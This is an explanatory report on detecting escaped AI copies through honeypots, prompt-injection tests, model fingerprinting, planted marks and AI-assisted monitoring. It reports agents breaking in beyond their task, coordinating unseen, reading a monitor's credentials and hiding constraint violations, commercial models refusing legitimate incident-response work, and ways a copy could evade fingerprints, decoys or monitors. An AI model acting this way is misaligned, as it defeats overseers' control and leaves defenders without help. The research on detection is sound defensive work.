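Investigators can sometimes take over a domain name that copies of a program are set to contact. In 2009, researchers at the University of California, Santa Barbara, studied a botnet called Torpig, whose machines calculated which domain names to contact next. The researchers did the same calculation and registered some of the names before the criminals did, so for ten days the infected machines contacted the researchers instead. They saw more than 1.2 million IP addresses, but identifiers in the messages showed that these belonged to only about 183,000 machines. Many internet connections change address from time to time, so counting escaped AI copies by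 IP address could greatly overestimate their number.

Some botnets have no central server, and each machine keeps a list of other members. Investigators can pose as a member and request these lists, but this method may miss machines behind firewalls, which don't accept connections from unknown sources.

BotMiner, a method published in 2008, looks for groups of computers that have similar traffic and are carrying out similar attacks. Investigators can use it without knowing how the machines communicate. It might also work quite well for finding AI copies that are hacking, since copies of one model with the same harness may well behave similarly.

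The OpenAI agents used their message board and an account on an outside storage service as meeting points. If investigators found an account like that on a machine hosting an escaped copy, the storage company could list the addresses of everything else that had logged in to it.

Copies of an AI may not need to meet, though, because a capable model can plan for itself, whereas an ordinary bot waits for orders. Copies with the same weights and goal might make compatible choices without exchanging a message. Investigators would also have far fewer chances to find a first lead. Torpig had 183,000 machines, while an AI that needs eight GPUs per copy might have only a handful of copies. Even if investigators found the meeting point, they might not be able to remove every copy.

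Bollinger and colleagues also report a suggestion that a rogue AI would repair the security flaw it had used to get into a machine, to keep other intruders out. Conficker, a worm that infected millions of Windows computers from 2008, also blocked the flaw it had come in through, so they are wrong to say that this has no direct analogue in human attacks. An unexplained repair to a server is therefore a reason to suspect an intruder, but only weak evidence that the intruder is an AI.

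### One automated visitor among billions

A copy may not stand out on the web just for being a program, because searchers can no longer safely assume that most visitors are people. In June 2026, Cloudflare, which handles traffic for millions of websites, found that bots were making 57.4% of requests for web pages on its network. The company's chief executive hadn't expected bots to overtake people until 2027, according to Observer's *Matthew Prince Wants Cloudflare to Gatekeep the Agentic Web* (2026).

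The figure depends on what is counted. This one covers requests for HTML pages, the basic documents that make up websites, according to Cloudflare Radar's *Worldwide Overview*. *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026) used Cloudflare's data on web requests more generally and got 35% for the third quarter. The security company DataDome found 26.5% across more than 75,000 customers' sites in the year to June, according to Help Net Security's *Nearly two-thirds of tested websites fail every bot test* (2026). Even at the lowest of these figures, automated traffic is far too common to be suspicious.

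Cloudflare handled an average of more than 81 million requests a second in 2025. An escaped copy making one request a second through Cloudflare's network would account for about one in 81 million of them.

AI agents make up a growing part of this traffic, and their ordinary behaviour now overlaps with what an escaped copy might do. Meta's personal agent, Muse, runs a browser on a machine in the cloud. Help Net Security's *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (2026) reports that Muse made 29.1 million requests in its first 12 days of full availability. In a sample DataDome examined, 99.3% of Muse's requests came from cloud and similar infrastructure, so a visit from a data centre no longer looks odd. Nearly 9% went to sensitive pages, such as those for login, payment or account creation. A program opening accounts from a data centre would have looked a lot like fraud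 a few years ago, but it could now be somebody's assistant.

Location doesn't narrow the search much either. Virginia, which has an unusual concentration of data centres, accounts for 27% of bot traffic in the United States, according to PPC Land. A copy on a rented server there would be one of many sources of automated traffic.

Most websites are poorly equipped to detect bots. DataDome, which sells bot protection and so has an interest in such results, tested popular sites with ten kinds of simulated bot. It found that 65.3% of the sites detected none of them, and only 2.4% stopped or challenged all ten. Even when a site recognises an agent, its operator may not know whose it is, because the requests come from an intermediary rather than directly from the user, as Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes.

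A software engineer interviewed by Bollinger and colleagues thought it would be "futile" to try to tell agents from people by their technical traces. He recommended treating agents like human intruders and watching for harmful activity instead. That is sensible advice for defending a company's network, but it does little to help find a copy that only does harmless things in public.

Web traffic is easier to use when investigators already have an IP address to search for, perhaps from the transfer of the weights. Websites usually log the address and time of each request, even when they fail to recognise a bot, so investigators could look for other requests from the same address. A company like Cloudflare could search millions of websites at once, without having to decide which of their other visitors were human.

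## Can an AI be recognised by how it behaves?

A server's records often show what a visitor did as well as where it connected from. The victim of a break-in may have every command the intruder typed, and anyone who has exchanged messages with an AI has what it wrote. Searchers can use this material to investigate whether the visitor is an AI and whether it is the missing model. These two questions need different evidence, and Hugging Face could answer only the first about its attackers in July.

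### Signs that an AI is at work

Bollinger and colleagues asked three experts, one each from cybersecurity practice, threat modelling and AI safety research, what would distinguish an AI acting on its own from a person using AI tools. All three put the most weight on what the AI produces and whether that is in proportion to the task. A human hacker who wants to disguise a program might rename a few variables and scramble one function. The cybersecurity practitioner expected an AI to scramble the whole codebase, because it has no reason to save time or effort. Two also mentioned a mismatch between skill and purpose, such as using techniques worthy of a government agency on a trivial target.

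The incidents of 2026 support this only partly. OpenAI's agents broke into a company mainly to learn how a scoring program worked, which is a very clear mismatch. But the Claude models in Anthropic's tests got in by guessing weak passwords and using other basic techniques that an amateur might use. Thoroughness also suggests only that an AI did the work, and a person may still have been directing it. The practitioner thought that people and AI working together may become the normal way to hack, and a criminal who hands the tedious parts to an agent will probably leave equally thorough results.

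The experts gave much less weight to timing. An AI that can work through the night can also limit its activity to office hours. Attackers have randomised their timing for years to look less mechanical, and an AI in no hurry might work at an ordinary pace without trying to deceive anyone. Bollinger and colleagues therefore rate round-the-clock activity as a low-value sign.

They rate an AI's decisions as a better way to recognise it than its timing, but a worse one than its output. A single step, such as the response to a blocked connection, looks almost the same whether a human or an AI takes it. A whole attack may reveal more differences. Human criminals often buy stolen passwords or tools from each other, which leaves traces in online marketplaces, whereas an AI might do everything itself. An AI might also do something that no sensible criminal would. For example, one expert described an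 AI that tried to submit fabricated research to an open-source repository.

All of this is informed opinion from three people, and there is little data to check it against. Security teams generally don't record whether an attack involved AI, because they have to stop it either way. The software engineer who called it "futile" to tell agents from people by their technical traces pointed out that both use the same devices, browsers and connections. He is probably right if the defender can only watch, but a defender who also controls what the visitor sees can do better by testing it.

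### Decoys that test their visitors

A honeypot has no legitimate users, so anyone who logs in is suspicious. An agent honeypot adds tests that an AI will respond to differently from a person or a script. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2024) describes an early example, which Palisade Research built to look like a badly secured server. Palisade gave it official-sounding web addresses, listed it on search engines that hackers use, and ran it from 10 IP addresses in various countries.

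The text that greeted each visitor included an instruction for any language model reading it to run a meaningless command before continuing its task. Hiding instructions in text that an AI will read is called prompt injection. A simple script can't understand the instruction, and a person has little reason to follow it. If a visitor ran the command, the decoy then displayed a request for the visitor's original instructions.

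A curious person might still type the command, so Reworr and Volkov also measured how quickly visitors responded. In their own tests, agents running on GPT-4o typically replied within 1.7 seconds, while people needed several seconds to read the message and type. Most ordinary scripts also responded within 1.7 seconds, so speed alone couldn't distinguish scripts from AI agents. One visitor obeyed the message but often paused for more than 10 seconds between commands, so Reworr and Volkov suspected it was a human.

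The decoys had recorded 8,130,731 attempts and 8 possible AI agents by January 2025, after about three months. *Hunting for AI Hackers* gives a slightly earlier count: seven visitors passed only the prompt injection test and one passed both tests. Mittelsteadt and colleagues report that by early 2026 the totals were over 21 million attempts, 14 possible agents and 3 confirmed ones. That is about one possible agent in every 1.5 million attempts.

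These numbers are weak evidence of how many AI agents are hacking today. The decoys mostly attracted people and programs looking for easy targets, and they would have missed any agent that ignored the message. The speed test is also less reliable now, because many newer models reason at length before they act. An escaped copy on slow hardware would be slower still, so it could easily take longer than 1.7 seconds and be mistaken for a person.

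Prompt injection also works less well than it used to. In *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026), five current models attacked decoy servers, some of which contained a well-known injection asking the agent to report which model it was. In 30 runs, no agent gave its true name. The agents sent 27 replies that were blank or gave a false name, which still showed that a language model had read the message. But every agent recognised the message as a prompt injection, and many then decided that the server was a trap. One advised its operator to flag the server in case other agents came across it. Copies that shared notes, as OpenAI's agents did on their message board, could all learn to avoid a decoy after one had visited it.

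Some newer traps don't depend on an agent obeying a message. *Cloak, Honey, Trap* presents 15 techniques, most of which avoid prompt injection, and reports that they protected all 11 practice machines they were tested on. However, they are mainly meant to stop an attacking agent, which is easier than finding out what it is. Outside security research, *Prompt Injection Experiment* (2026) put instructions on ordinary web pages in tiny white text that people couldn't see, and counted a visitor as fully confirmed only if it sent back both a code and its own name. Given how Pasquini and colleagues' agents behaved, the code is probably more useful than the name.

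### Where decoys could catch an escaped copy

Ten decoys cover very little of the internet. One of the Claude models in Anthropic's incidents scanned about 9,000 targets. An escaped copy that scanned 9,000 random addresses, out of roughly 3.7 billion usable ones on the internet, would have about a 1 in 41,000 chance of hitting one of ten decoys. Amazon's honeypot network, MadPot, has tens of thousands of sensors, and 20,000 sensors would raise the chance to about 5% if each could recognise an agent. Mittelsteadt and colleagues recommend that companies already running honeypots add at least basic tests for agents, which is surely cheaper than building a new network.

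But a copy would look for things it needs rather than choose at random, so Mittelsteadt and colleagues suggest setting up decoy GPU clusters, stores of cloud passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. They think these decoys could provide one of the few early warnings of an AI acting outside human control. They admit that nobody yet knows how to tell such an AI from an equally autonomous one that still answers to a person. A GPU decoy would therefore produce a list of suspicious agents, most of which would probably be working for criminals.

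One useful proposal for this search is for the AI company to plant decoy files on its own systems. The files would look like model weights and raise an alarm when anyone opens, edits or moves them. No employee has a reason to touch them, so false alarms should be rare. An alarm would also come while the developer could still shut the AI down.

Decoys have to be convincing. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite an experiment in which all 120 professional hackers interacted extensively with decoys in a network, even when warned that it contained some. AI agents may be more careful. Pasquini and colleagues cite a hacking agent called Rouxii that correctly identified 97% of open-source honeypots when its prompt listed what to look for, and 19% when it didn't. An escaped copy could presumably read the same list, but those honeypots were widely available decoys, which are easier to recognise than custom-built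 ones.

A decoy also catches only an AI that touches it. A copy that rented its GPUs and earned money by writing product descriptions would have no reason to break into anything.

### Three ways to fingerprint a model

Once searchers have an AI's words or commands, they can look for a model fingerprint. The three main approaches differ in what searchers need and how well each works if someone changes the copy.

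| Fingerprint | Needed from the suspect | Needed beforehand | After a changed prompt | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to chosen questions | Replies to the searchers' questions | Access to the original model | Usually works | Little evidence |
| Habits in ordinary writing | Text it wrote for any reason | Samples of the original's writing | Often works | Little evidence |
| Planted marks | Usually, replies to particular questions | Special training before the escape | Usually works | Often works, unless whoever runs the copy tries to defeat it |

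The gap in the last column matters because a person or an AI could train an escaped copy further quite cheaply. Most experiments have instead tested the same model with new instructions or in a different application.

### Asking it questions

*LLMmap* (2024) introduced fingerprinting by questions. It asks eight questions that different models tend to answer differently, and a classifier trained on known models' answers picks the closest match. In its original tests, it distinguished 42 model versions with more than 95% accuracy, and it still worked when the application gave the model instructions that the tester couldn't see.

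Searchers looking for one missing model only need to know whether the model in front of them is the one they want. TRAP, a method from the same year by Gubri and colleagues, suits this narrower question better. The searcher asks the model for something arbitrary, such as a random number, and adds a string of characters that steers the target model towards one particular answer. Other models given the string have no special tendency to choose that answer. TRAP recognised the target more than 95% of the time and wrongly flagged fewer than 0.2% of other models.

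That false positive rate is low enough to be useful. If investigators sent the question to all 175,000 openly reachable Ollama servers that SentinelOne and Censys found in January, they would get at most about 350 false matches, and repeating the test with other strings could eliminate most of those. Building the strings requires access to the target's weights, which the developer has because it still holds the original copy.

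The main limit is that investigators need the suspect to answer their questions. Any competent copy would keep its inference program private, so they couldn't query it directly. If it deals with the public, they might be able to email it or chat with it, but it might refuse to answer, give a misleading answer or recognise eight strange questions in a row as a test.

### Reading what it writes anyway

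Models also have recognisable habits when nobody is testing them. Sun and colleagues trained a classifier on ordinary chatbot replies from five companies' models, and it identified the right company 97% of the time. Word choice was a strong clue, but the classifier could still find differences after another model had rewritten, translated or summarised the replies, which suggests that the habits involve more than word choice.

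A hacking agent mostly writes commands, which give a classifier less information than prose does. In May 2026, Mittelsteadt and colleagues noted that nobody had demonstrated fingerprinting on an agent inside a honeypot, where text may be short and mixed with commands. By November, Pasquini and colleagues had done so using decoys that make the agent write prose.

One decoy appears to hold the passwords for a group of electricity substations. To connect, the agent must state which model it is, supposedly so that the server can send it requests correctly. It must then write several short documents, such as a log entry and a risk assessment, before it can have the passwords. To an agent this looks like ordinary office bureaucracy. Software then breaks the documents into overlapping strings of two to five characters, counts them, and gives more weight to strings that are less common across all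 the samples. The resulting list of numbers describes the agent's style, and the software chooses the known model whose average is closest to it.

On the two decoys that used both stated name and writing style, the software identified the right model out of 15 in 90–92% of runs, mostly because agents gave their names. From writing alone, it was right 36–54% of the time, compared with 7% for guessing. Some models were much easier to recognise than others. Pooled across the decoys, accuracy from writing alone was 81% for Grok 4.6, 44% for Claude Opus 5 and 21% for GLM-5.3.

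About a third of the runs included at least one false model name. On the substation decoy, 13 of the 15 models at some point gave their name as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an old model that is no longer available. Pasquini and colleagues found that the true name is usually the first one that isn't a placeholder or a retired model. This rule was right in 89% of runs, compared with 76% for taking the first name given.

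An AI in hiding would have more reason to lie, so the researchers also told six models to conceal their identity and give a particular false name. The agents nearly always obeyed, and accuracy based on names fell from 95% to 8%, while accuracy based on writing fell only from 81% to 77%. This is encouraging, but the test conditions were favourable. The software had already been given examples of these models doing this kind of task, which is why its accuracy started so much higher than in the main experiment. The agents were also told to hide their names, not to change how they wrote, and a capable model may be quite good at imitating another style.

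Pasquini and colleagues did not test their method on models that had undergone further training. It would probably work better after a small change than a large one, but an escaped copy may no longer write like the original after months of modification.

Other researchers have identified models without asking the agent to write anything. According to Pasquini and colleagues, a method called Trace identified the right family of models in 98% of sessions using only the commands agents typed. The test included only seven models, all attempting the same exercise. Another team identified which of 14 models was behind a web-browsing agent, using the actions and timings that a website can record. This matters for finding an escaped copy because the copy might visit many websites without attacking any of them.

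The harness, the software that runs the model as an agent, can also be recognised by how it behaves. One of Pasquini and colleagues' decoys delays its reply for 150 seconds to see when the harness times out, and shows passwords in several formats to see which ones the harness hides from the model. It picked the correct harness out of four in 92% of runs. This can't show which model is attacking, since one harness can run many models. It could help link two break-ins if an escaped copy used an unusual harness that it had written for itself.

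The decoys have caught a few real attackers on the open internet. One was identified as DeepSeek V4.1 running in DeepSeek's own harness, although neither had been part of the experiments. That presumably worked because the agent gave its name. The writing test can only choose among models it has samples of, so it would label a missing model as the known model it most resembled. To avoid that, the developer would have to run the original model against the decoy a few times and add the results, which takes no retraining. But developers may not want to share samples of an unreleased model with everyone who operates a decoy.

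### Planting a mark before an escape

A developer can also prepare for losing a model by training a secret into its weights. In the simplest version, the model learns to give a particular odd answer to a particular odd question. Other models are very unlikely to give the same answer, so a few correct answers would be strong evidence that a model is the developer's.

Ordinary further training doesn't necessarily remove such marks. In 2025, Nasery and colleagues planted 24,576 question-and-answer pairs in an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, and the pairs persisted after standard fine-tuning. A large supply is useful because investigators reveal one of the secret questions each time they ask it. Gloaguen and colleagues say that memorised answers often don't survive fine-tuning or the compression of a model to use less memory. They instead trained models to leave a faint statistical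 pattern in everything they write on a chosen subject or in a chosen language, such as French. Investigators might then find the mark in ordinary French text without asking a secret question.

A mark is much harder to protect against someone deliberately trying to defeat it. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025), Nasery and another group of colleagues attacked ten recent fingerprinting methods as someone hiding a stolen model might, and defeated all ten while keeping the model useful. This is probably the fairest test for this search, because an escaped copy, or a person helping it, would control the machine that runs the model and could change or filter its answers. Planted marks still seem worthwhile, since they take little effort to add and a copy may have no information about them. But a suspect that doesn't show the mark could still be the escaped copy.

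### What would a match prove?

Correctly fingerprinting an attacker's model as Claude Opus 5 wouldn't show that a copy has escaped. Many people use such models through paid services, and their agents would behave the same way as an escaped copy running on stolen GPUs.

A match would be much stronger evidence if the developer had never released the model. Nobody outside the company should have its output, so even one convincing match on a stranger's server would justify an urgent investigation. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack had not been released. If OpenAI could have checked the attacker's commands against samples of that model in the first few days, it might have realised sooner that it was responsible. A match would still not have shown whether the model had escaped or, as really happened, was acting from inside OpenAI's own systems.

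For a released model, the developer could search its logs for the text investigators had found. If the fingerprint matched but the developer's servers had never produced the text, that would be fairly strong evidence that a copy was running somewhere else. But this check needs complete logs. Other cloud companies host some of the same models, and some let business customers switch off logging altogether, as Bollinger and colleagues note.

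Watermarks might help in a similar way. Mittelsteadt and colleagues suggest checking an agent's text for a watermark, such as Google's SynthID-Text, to identify the company providing the model. The company's software adds the watermark as it chooses each word. The watermark isn't part of the weights, so an escaped copy running on different software would write without it. Text with a model's usual habits but no watermark could point to an unofficial copy, although short or heavily edited text may also show no watermark.

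### Reports from people who meet it

Most of these methods begin with someone noticing an AI and saving what it wrote. The closest thing to a system for collecting such material is the Loss of Control Observatory, run by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. It looks for signs of deception, scheming or disobedience in conversations with AI systems that people have posted online. Between October 2025 and March 2026, it found 698 credible incidents in more than 183,000 public transcripts, or about one in 260.

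These incidents all involved misbehaviour by AI systems in normal use, not by escaped models. They also can't show how common misbehaviour is, because people tend to post the conversations they find surprising. Bollinger and colleagues still rate collecting such transcripts as high in both feasibility and value. Outsiders can also do this without an AI company's permission, which isn't true of most other methods.

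This approach would need changes to work for an escaped copy, which has no customers to post its conversations. Those most likely to encounter one are freelancers it hires, companies it tries to sell to, and owners of servers it has broken into. Bollinger and colleagues cite research suggesting that, for an AI running on private hardware, a report from one of them may be the only outside record that it exists. Public databases of AI incidents already accept reports, but no government or company has committed to investigating them.

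A freelancer would also have to suspect that the client was an AI, and might not care as long as the client paid. If they did file a report, the original messages would be the most useful thing to attach, because investigators could not fingerprint the AI from a summary in the freelancer's own words.

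## What does it add to have AI systems do the monitoring?

Investigators can draw up lists of suspects from computing, payment and network records, or from a model's writing style, but almost everyone on such a list will be innocent. Suppose a group of cloud companies has 10 million customer accounts, and escaped AIs control 10 of them. Even an impressive detector, one that catches 99% of the escaped AIs and wrongly flags only 1% of innocent accounts, would flag about 10 AIs and 100,000 innocent customers. Only about 1 in 10,000 flagged accounts would belong to an AI.

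More tests shorten the list quickly if their errors are independent. The table shows the accounts that test positive every time, first under that assumption and then under a less optimistic one, in which each later test flags 30% of the innocent customers still on the list.

| Positive tests | Escaped AIs left | Innocent accounts left (unrelated errors) | Share that are AIs | Innocent accounts left (overlapping errors) | Share that are AIs |
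|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.9 | 100,000 | 0.01% | 100,000 | 0.01% |
| 2 | 9.8 | 1,000 | 1% | 30,000 | 0.03% |
| 3 | 9.7 | 10 | 49% | 9,000 | 0.1% |

If the tests' errors are unrelated, each test is 99 times as likely to flag an escaped AI as it is to flag an innocent account (99% divided by 1%), so each positive result multiplies the odds that the account belongs to an escaped AI by 99. Three positives multiply the starting odds of one to a million by about 970,000, making them almost even. If the errors overlap, the second and third tests multiply the odds by only 3.3 each (99% divided by 30%).

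False alarms from different checks are likely to overlap. An identity check, a GPU monitor and a traffic classifier might all flag the same small company because it's a new AI startup. The next test has to look for something that distinguishes escaped AIs from AI startups, such as a fingerprint match with an unreleased model or a network record of a developer's weights arriving at the company's server.

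Requiring several positive results also misses some real cases. If each test caught only half of the escaped AIs, about one of the ten would test positive on all three. A copy that could avoid just one of the tests would not be flagged.

### Why agents are hard to detect

Nobody has shown that any detector can catch 99% of escaped AIs. Mittelsteadt and colleagues, who focus mainly on agents that hack, give three reasons to expect detection to be difficult.

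The first is that agents can keep changing what they do. Security software mostly looks for known threats, such as malicious files, or for unusual network activity. Human intruders develop habits that help investigators recognise them, but an agent can write new code for each break-in. In 2025 Google documented malware called PROMPTFLUX, which contained an instruction for Google's Gemini model to rewrite the malware's entire source code every hour. Agents can also blend in with the growing number of AI agents that companies use for their own IT work.

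This is probably right about code and tools, which are easy to change. It may be less true of the model's underlying habits, since researchers could often recognise a model in the fingerprinting experiments even when it was told to give a false name. Mittelsteadt and colleagues accept that agents may leave some recognisable signs, but expect these to be harder to establish than a human attacker's and to go out of date sooner.

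Their second reason is that an attacker can split its work among several models and companies, so that no single company sees enough to be suspicious. In one experiment they cite, which used models that are now very old, splitting malicious programming tasks between Llama 70B and Claude 3 Opus succeeded 43% of the time, compared with 3% for either model alone. An escaped copy has its own weights and may not need another company's model, but its bank, cloud company and victims would still each hold a different part of the evidence.

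Finally, agents could attack a huge number of targets at once and overwhelm the people who review alarms. Organisations that share warnings about attacks also tend to cover only one industry or country. But an escaped copy that attacked hundreds of companies would give each of them a chance to catch it. Mittelsteadt and colleagues themselves cite modelling in which fairly small improvements in detection greatly reduce an attacker's chance of success, because the attacker risks discovery each time it has to retry.

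### Can AI sort the alarms?

Security teams already receive more alarms than they can read. According to a study that Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite, the average security operations centre gets 4,484 a day and never reviews 67% of them. In some workplaces, up to 99% of alarms are false.

Checking the 100,000 innocent accounts in the example would take a person about 17 years of full-time work at 20 minutes each. An AI could look up each company, compare its stated business with what its GPUs were doing, and report only the accounts that didn't make sense. In Anthropic's search of its old test records, Claude has already reviewed 9.2 million flagged transcripts, which would have taken people about 380 working years at five minutes each.

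The gains in published tests are much too small for the search. In controlled testing by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, analysts with an AI assistant finished investigations 45–61% faster than analysts without one, and were more accurate. That would cut the 17 years to about 7 to 9.

Mittelsteadt and colleagues also describe an exercise in which CyberAlly, a partly autonomous agent trained on two years of incident records, worked alongside human analysts on a simulated network. The analysts had half as many alarms to review, and the average response time fell from eight hours to 90 minutes. But halving 100,000 false alarms would still leave 50,000, and investigators would need to get down to perhaps a few dozen. Ninety minutes is also longer than it took to set up each new copy in Palisade's experiments, although the machines in those experiments were badly defended.

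Microsoft researchers tested a harder task in 2025 with a benchmark called ExCyTIn-Bench. They staged eight multi-step attacks in a test cloud environment, collected 57 tables of logs, and wrote a program to generate 589 questions about what had happened. An agent had to search the logs to answer them, and could earn partial credit. The best model scored 0.37 out of 1, and the average was 0.25. Today's models would probably do a lot better. But all the questions were about attacks that had really taken place, so the benchmark didn't measure how often an agent would report an attack in an innocent customer's records, which is the most important number for this search.

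Several companies sell AI tools for sorting alarms and report large time savings. Mittelsteadt and colleagues note that there are few independent tests in real workplaces.

### Joining records and asking questions

AI may help more by combining evidence from different sources. A bank identifies a customer by its legal name, a cloud company by an account number, and a network operator by an IP address. Matching these records is tedious because the formats differ and the names rarely agree exactly, but language models are good at this sort of work.

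Suppose the developer knows that a terabyte of data left its network on 3 March. The monitoring AI could check which of the 100,000 flagged accounts received about that much data in the next few days. Some innocent startups would have downloaded a large model that week, but most wouldn't have, so this test could rule out far more of them than another check for signs of AI work.

The companies would first have to share the records, and privacy law may restrict that. Mittelsteadt and colleagues point to cryptographic methods that could let a central body notice the same agent in several incident reports without learning which organisations filed them. Few organisations use these methods yet.

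An AI could also question the suspects. No cloud company has enough staff to write to 100,000 customers, ask what they are running and check the replies, but a language model could do it in a day or so. A real startup can describe its product and put an employee on a video call. An escaped AI could invent a company, but every detail it gave could be checked. The drawback is that the questions would warn the escaped AI that somebody was looking. There doesn't seem to be any published test of this, so it's hard to say how many innocent customers would give odd answers or ignore the message.

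### When the AI refuses to investigate

The best real example of AI helping with this kind of investigation comes from the attack on Hugging Face. After its AI system raised the alarm, the company used AI agents to go through the attacker's roughly 17,000 actions. By the company's own estimate, this took hours instead of the usual days. The attack was moving quickly, so a reconstruction that arrived days later would have been much less useful.

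The AI analysis nearly failed because the investigators had to submit large amounts of real attack code, and the safety filters on commercial models, which couldn't distinguish defenders from attackers, blocked the requests. Fortune (2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work". Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. OpenAI confirms that Hugging Face was already reconstructing the attack with open models when the two companies made contact.

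People drew different lessons from this. CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* quotes Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher at King's College London, who thinks restricting legitimate defenders puts them at a disadvantage while attackers can still get capable models. Shrenik Kothari, a financial analyst, wants companies to keep the filters but give different users different levels of access. OpenAI did something like this when it brought Hugging Face into its trusted access programme, but only after the attack.

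Kothari's approach seems better for companies that can prove who they are in advance. It wouldn't have helped Hugging Face on the weekend of the attack, and a small company that finds an intruder on its server is unlikely to have applied for special access. SC Media reports that Hugging Face advises companies to have a capable model checked and ready to run on their own machines before an incident.

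Another reason to prepare a model from a different developer is that the model chosen to investigate an attack might be the same one carrying it out. Hugging Face didn't know at first which model was attacking it. One of the attackers was GPT-5.6 Sol, which anyone could use through OpenAI's paid service, so Hugging Face could have unknowingly chosen it for the investigation.

### Does AI rescue anomaly detection?

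Having AI systems sort alarms doesn't help if nothing raises an alarm about the machine running the escaped copy. A security engineer told Bollinger and colleagues that automatic detection of anything unusual had never really succeeded, despite years of attempts.

An AI safety researcher interviewed for the same study argued instead that looking for anomalies is the best available way to find a threat nobody has seen before. The engineer is surely right about the track record, but the lists of known threats he prefers can't yet include an escaped AI.

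Language models might improve that record somewhat. Unusual behaviour is extremely common on real networks, and somebody has to investigate each case to see whether it matters. If an AI can do that cheaply, a company can tolerate a detector whose alerts are mostly false alarms. But if the escaped copy behaves like an ordinary customer, the detector won't flag it for investigation, and the researcher conceded that a sufficiently advanced AI could do this.

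Developers could also create the missing examples by releasing autonomous agents in controlled environments and recording how they behave, as Bollinger and colleagues recommend. Security teams could then write rules based on the recorded behavior. These rules would be most useful for models similar to the ones recorded, and would need updating with each new generation.

### Asking the original where its copy went

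The developer of a missing model still has the original weights, so it could use the original to help find the copy. The two start out identical, so they should have similar habits. The developer could put the original in a sealed simulation, with the same tools and notes that the copy had when it left, and watch what it does across a thousand runs.

Suppose a test copy of the AI rents GPUs from the same cloud company in 40% of the runs, and that company has only 5% of the market. If the escaped copy behaves the same way, searchers who start with that company have a 40% chance of looking in the right place. They could also learn how the escaped copy would name its accounts or try to earn money. All of this depends on the copies having consistent preferences, and nobody appears to have tested whether one copy of a model can predict where another would go.

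The main problem with using the original model to predict what an escaped copy will do is that the original deserves the least trust when it is most useful. If the model escaped because of something in its weights, the original has the same inclination and may not cooperate. If the original is trustworthy, something else must have made the copy leave, perhaps a strange instruction or further training after somebody stole it. The two are then less alike, so the original's predictions will be worse.

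The AI doing the search and the escaped copy might also collude. A threat modelling researcher interviewed by Bollinger and colleagues suggested that if the same model runs both inside and outside an organisation, the outside copy could work with the inside one to get information out. He was thinking of data theft, but a model helping with a search would know which accounts were under suspicion, and that information would be very useful to the escaped copy. There is no known case of this, but the OpenAI agents in July did cooperate through a message board that nobody had authorised.

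The original and the copy might be able to collude without exchanging a message. If the original worked out that it was looking for a copy of itself, it could leave the most likely hiding place off its list, and the copy could count on that. The copy could also guess that its developer would run these simulations, and deliberately do something it wouldn't normally do.

Even honest copies are likely to overlook the same things. Different language models also do this to some extent. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 of them in 2025 and found that, on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two copies of the same model would presumably do so even more often. So asking several copies to review an account is much like running the overlapping tests in the table.

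Still, the method seems worth trying if searchers use it only to add places to the search. A bad suggestion wastes the time spent checking it. Ruling out a place because the original rates it unlikely is much riskier, since nobody would then check it.

### Can people trust the monitor?

A developer that doesn't trust the missing model's close relatives could use an older or smaller model, but that model may not be clever enough. In 2025, Joshua Engels and colleagues studied weaker models overseeing stronger ones in four games. They measured the gap in ability in Elo points, which are also used to rate chess players. They estimated that at a gap of 400 points, the weaker model would succeed about 52% of the time in a debate game, but only 9–14% of the time in the other three.

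The search is less one-sided than those games. The monitor can read bank and network records that the escaped AI has never seen and can't alter, and people can check the monitor's work. If the evidence is good enough, the monitor might not need to outwit the AI. Its job would be much harder if it had to rely on what the escaped AI told it.

Much of what a monitor reads comes from the system it is investigating. An escaped AI could put text meant to mislead the monitor in a file name, a command or a reply to a customer service question. This is prompt injection, which honeypots also use against agents. Mittelsteadt and colleagues warn that attackers could also target the tools and software around the monitoring model. The OpenAI agents came close to this when they read the credentials for the company's monitoring tool.

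A monitor can also fail without interference. Mittelsteadt and colleagues worry that a system meant to reduce the number of alarms could close real cases to keep the number down. They point out that early versions of Claude Mythos Preview sometimes pushed through safety constraints to finish difficult tasks, and occasionally hid that they had done so. Asking the monitor to explain its decisions only partly solves this, because the explanation may not match how the model reached its conclusion, and a badly designed explanation can make analysts more confident than they should be.

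When a monitor wrongly clears an account, usually nobody finds out, whereas someone does notice a false alarm. Anthropic, for example, discovered only by chance that its first AI-assisted search had missed the January incident.

A developer could measure these misses by planting test cases. It could rent servers under false names, run its own model on them as an escaped copy might, and count how many the monitor finds. If the monitor finds all 30 of 30 planted copies, the developer can be about 95% confident that it misses fewer than 10% of cases like those. The result wouldn't apply to an AI that hides in a way the developer hadn't thought of, but it would be much better than no measurement.

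How much the monitor may do alone is a separate decision. In the CyberAlly exercise, the analysts began by reviewing everything the agent produced and approving every critical action. They let it handle routine decisions alone only after it had proved reliable. That approach is sensible for ordinary security work, where mistakes come to light fairly often, but it is less reassuring here, because a monitor could spend years correctly clearing innocent customers without anyone learning whether it would detect an escaped AI.

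### AI tools that would hunt a rogue AI

The monitors discussed so far read records. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considers using AI tools to fight a rogue AI. His paper, written for the research organisation RAND, is about an extreme emergency in which the rogue AI has spread around the world, or is about to, and threatens a catastrophe. He also examines shutting down the internet and setting off nuclear weapons in space to destroy electronics on the ground. He thinks AI tools are more likely to work than either of these, though he calls them highly speculative.

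Programs of one type, which Vermeer calls digital vermin, would copy themselves onto as many computers as possible and use up the processing power, leaving less for the rogue AI without having to find it. They would need to be good at hacking, and to keep modifying themselves as the AI fought back. Ideally they would have a kill switch, but Vermeer treats this as optional, partly because the rogue AI might discover the switch and use it. Without one, people would be releasing a second self-replicating program they couldn't stop.

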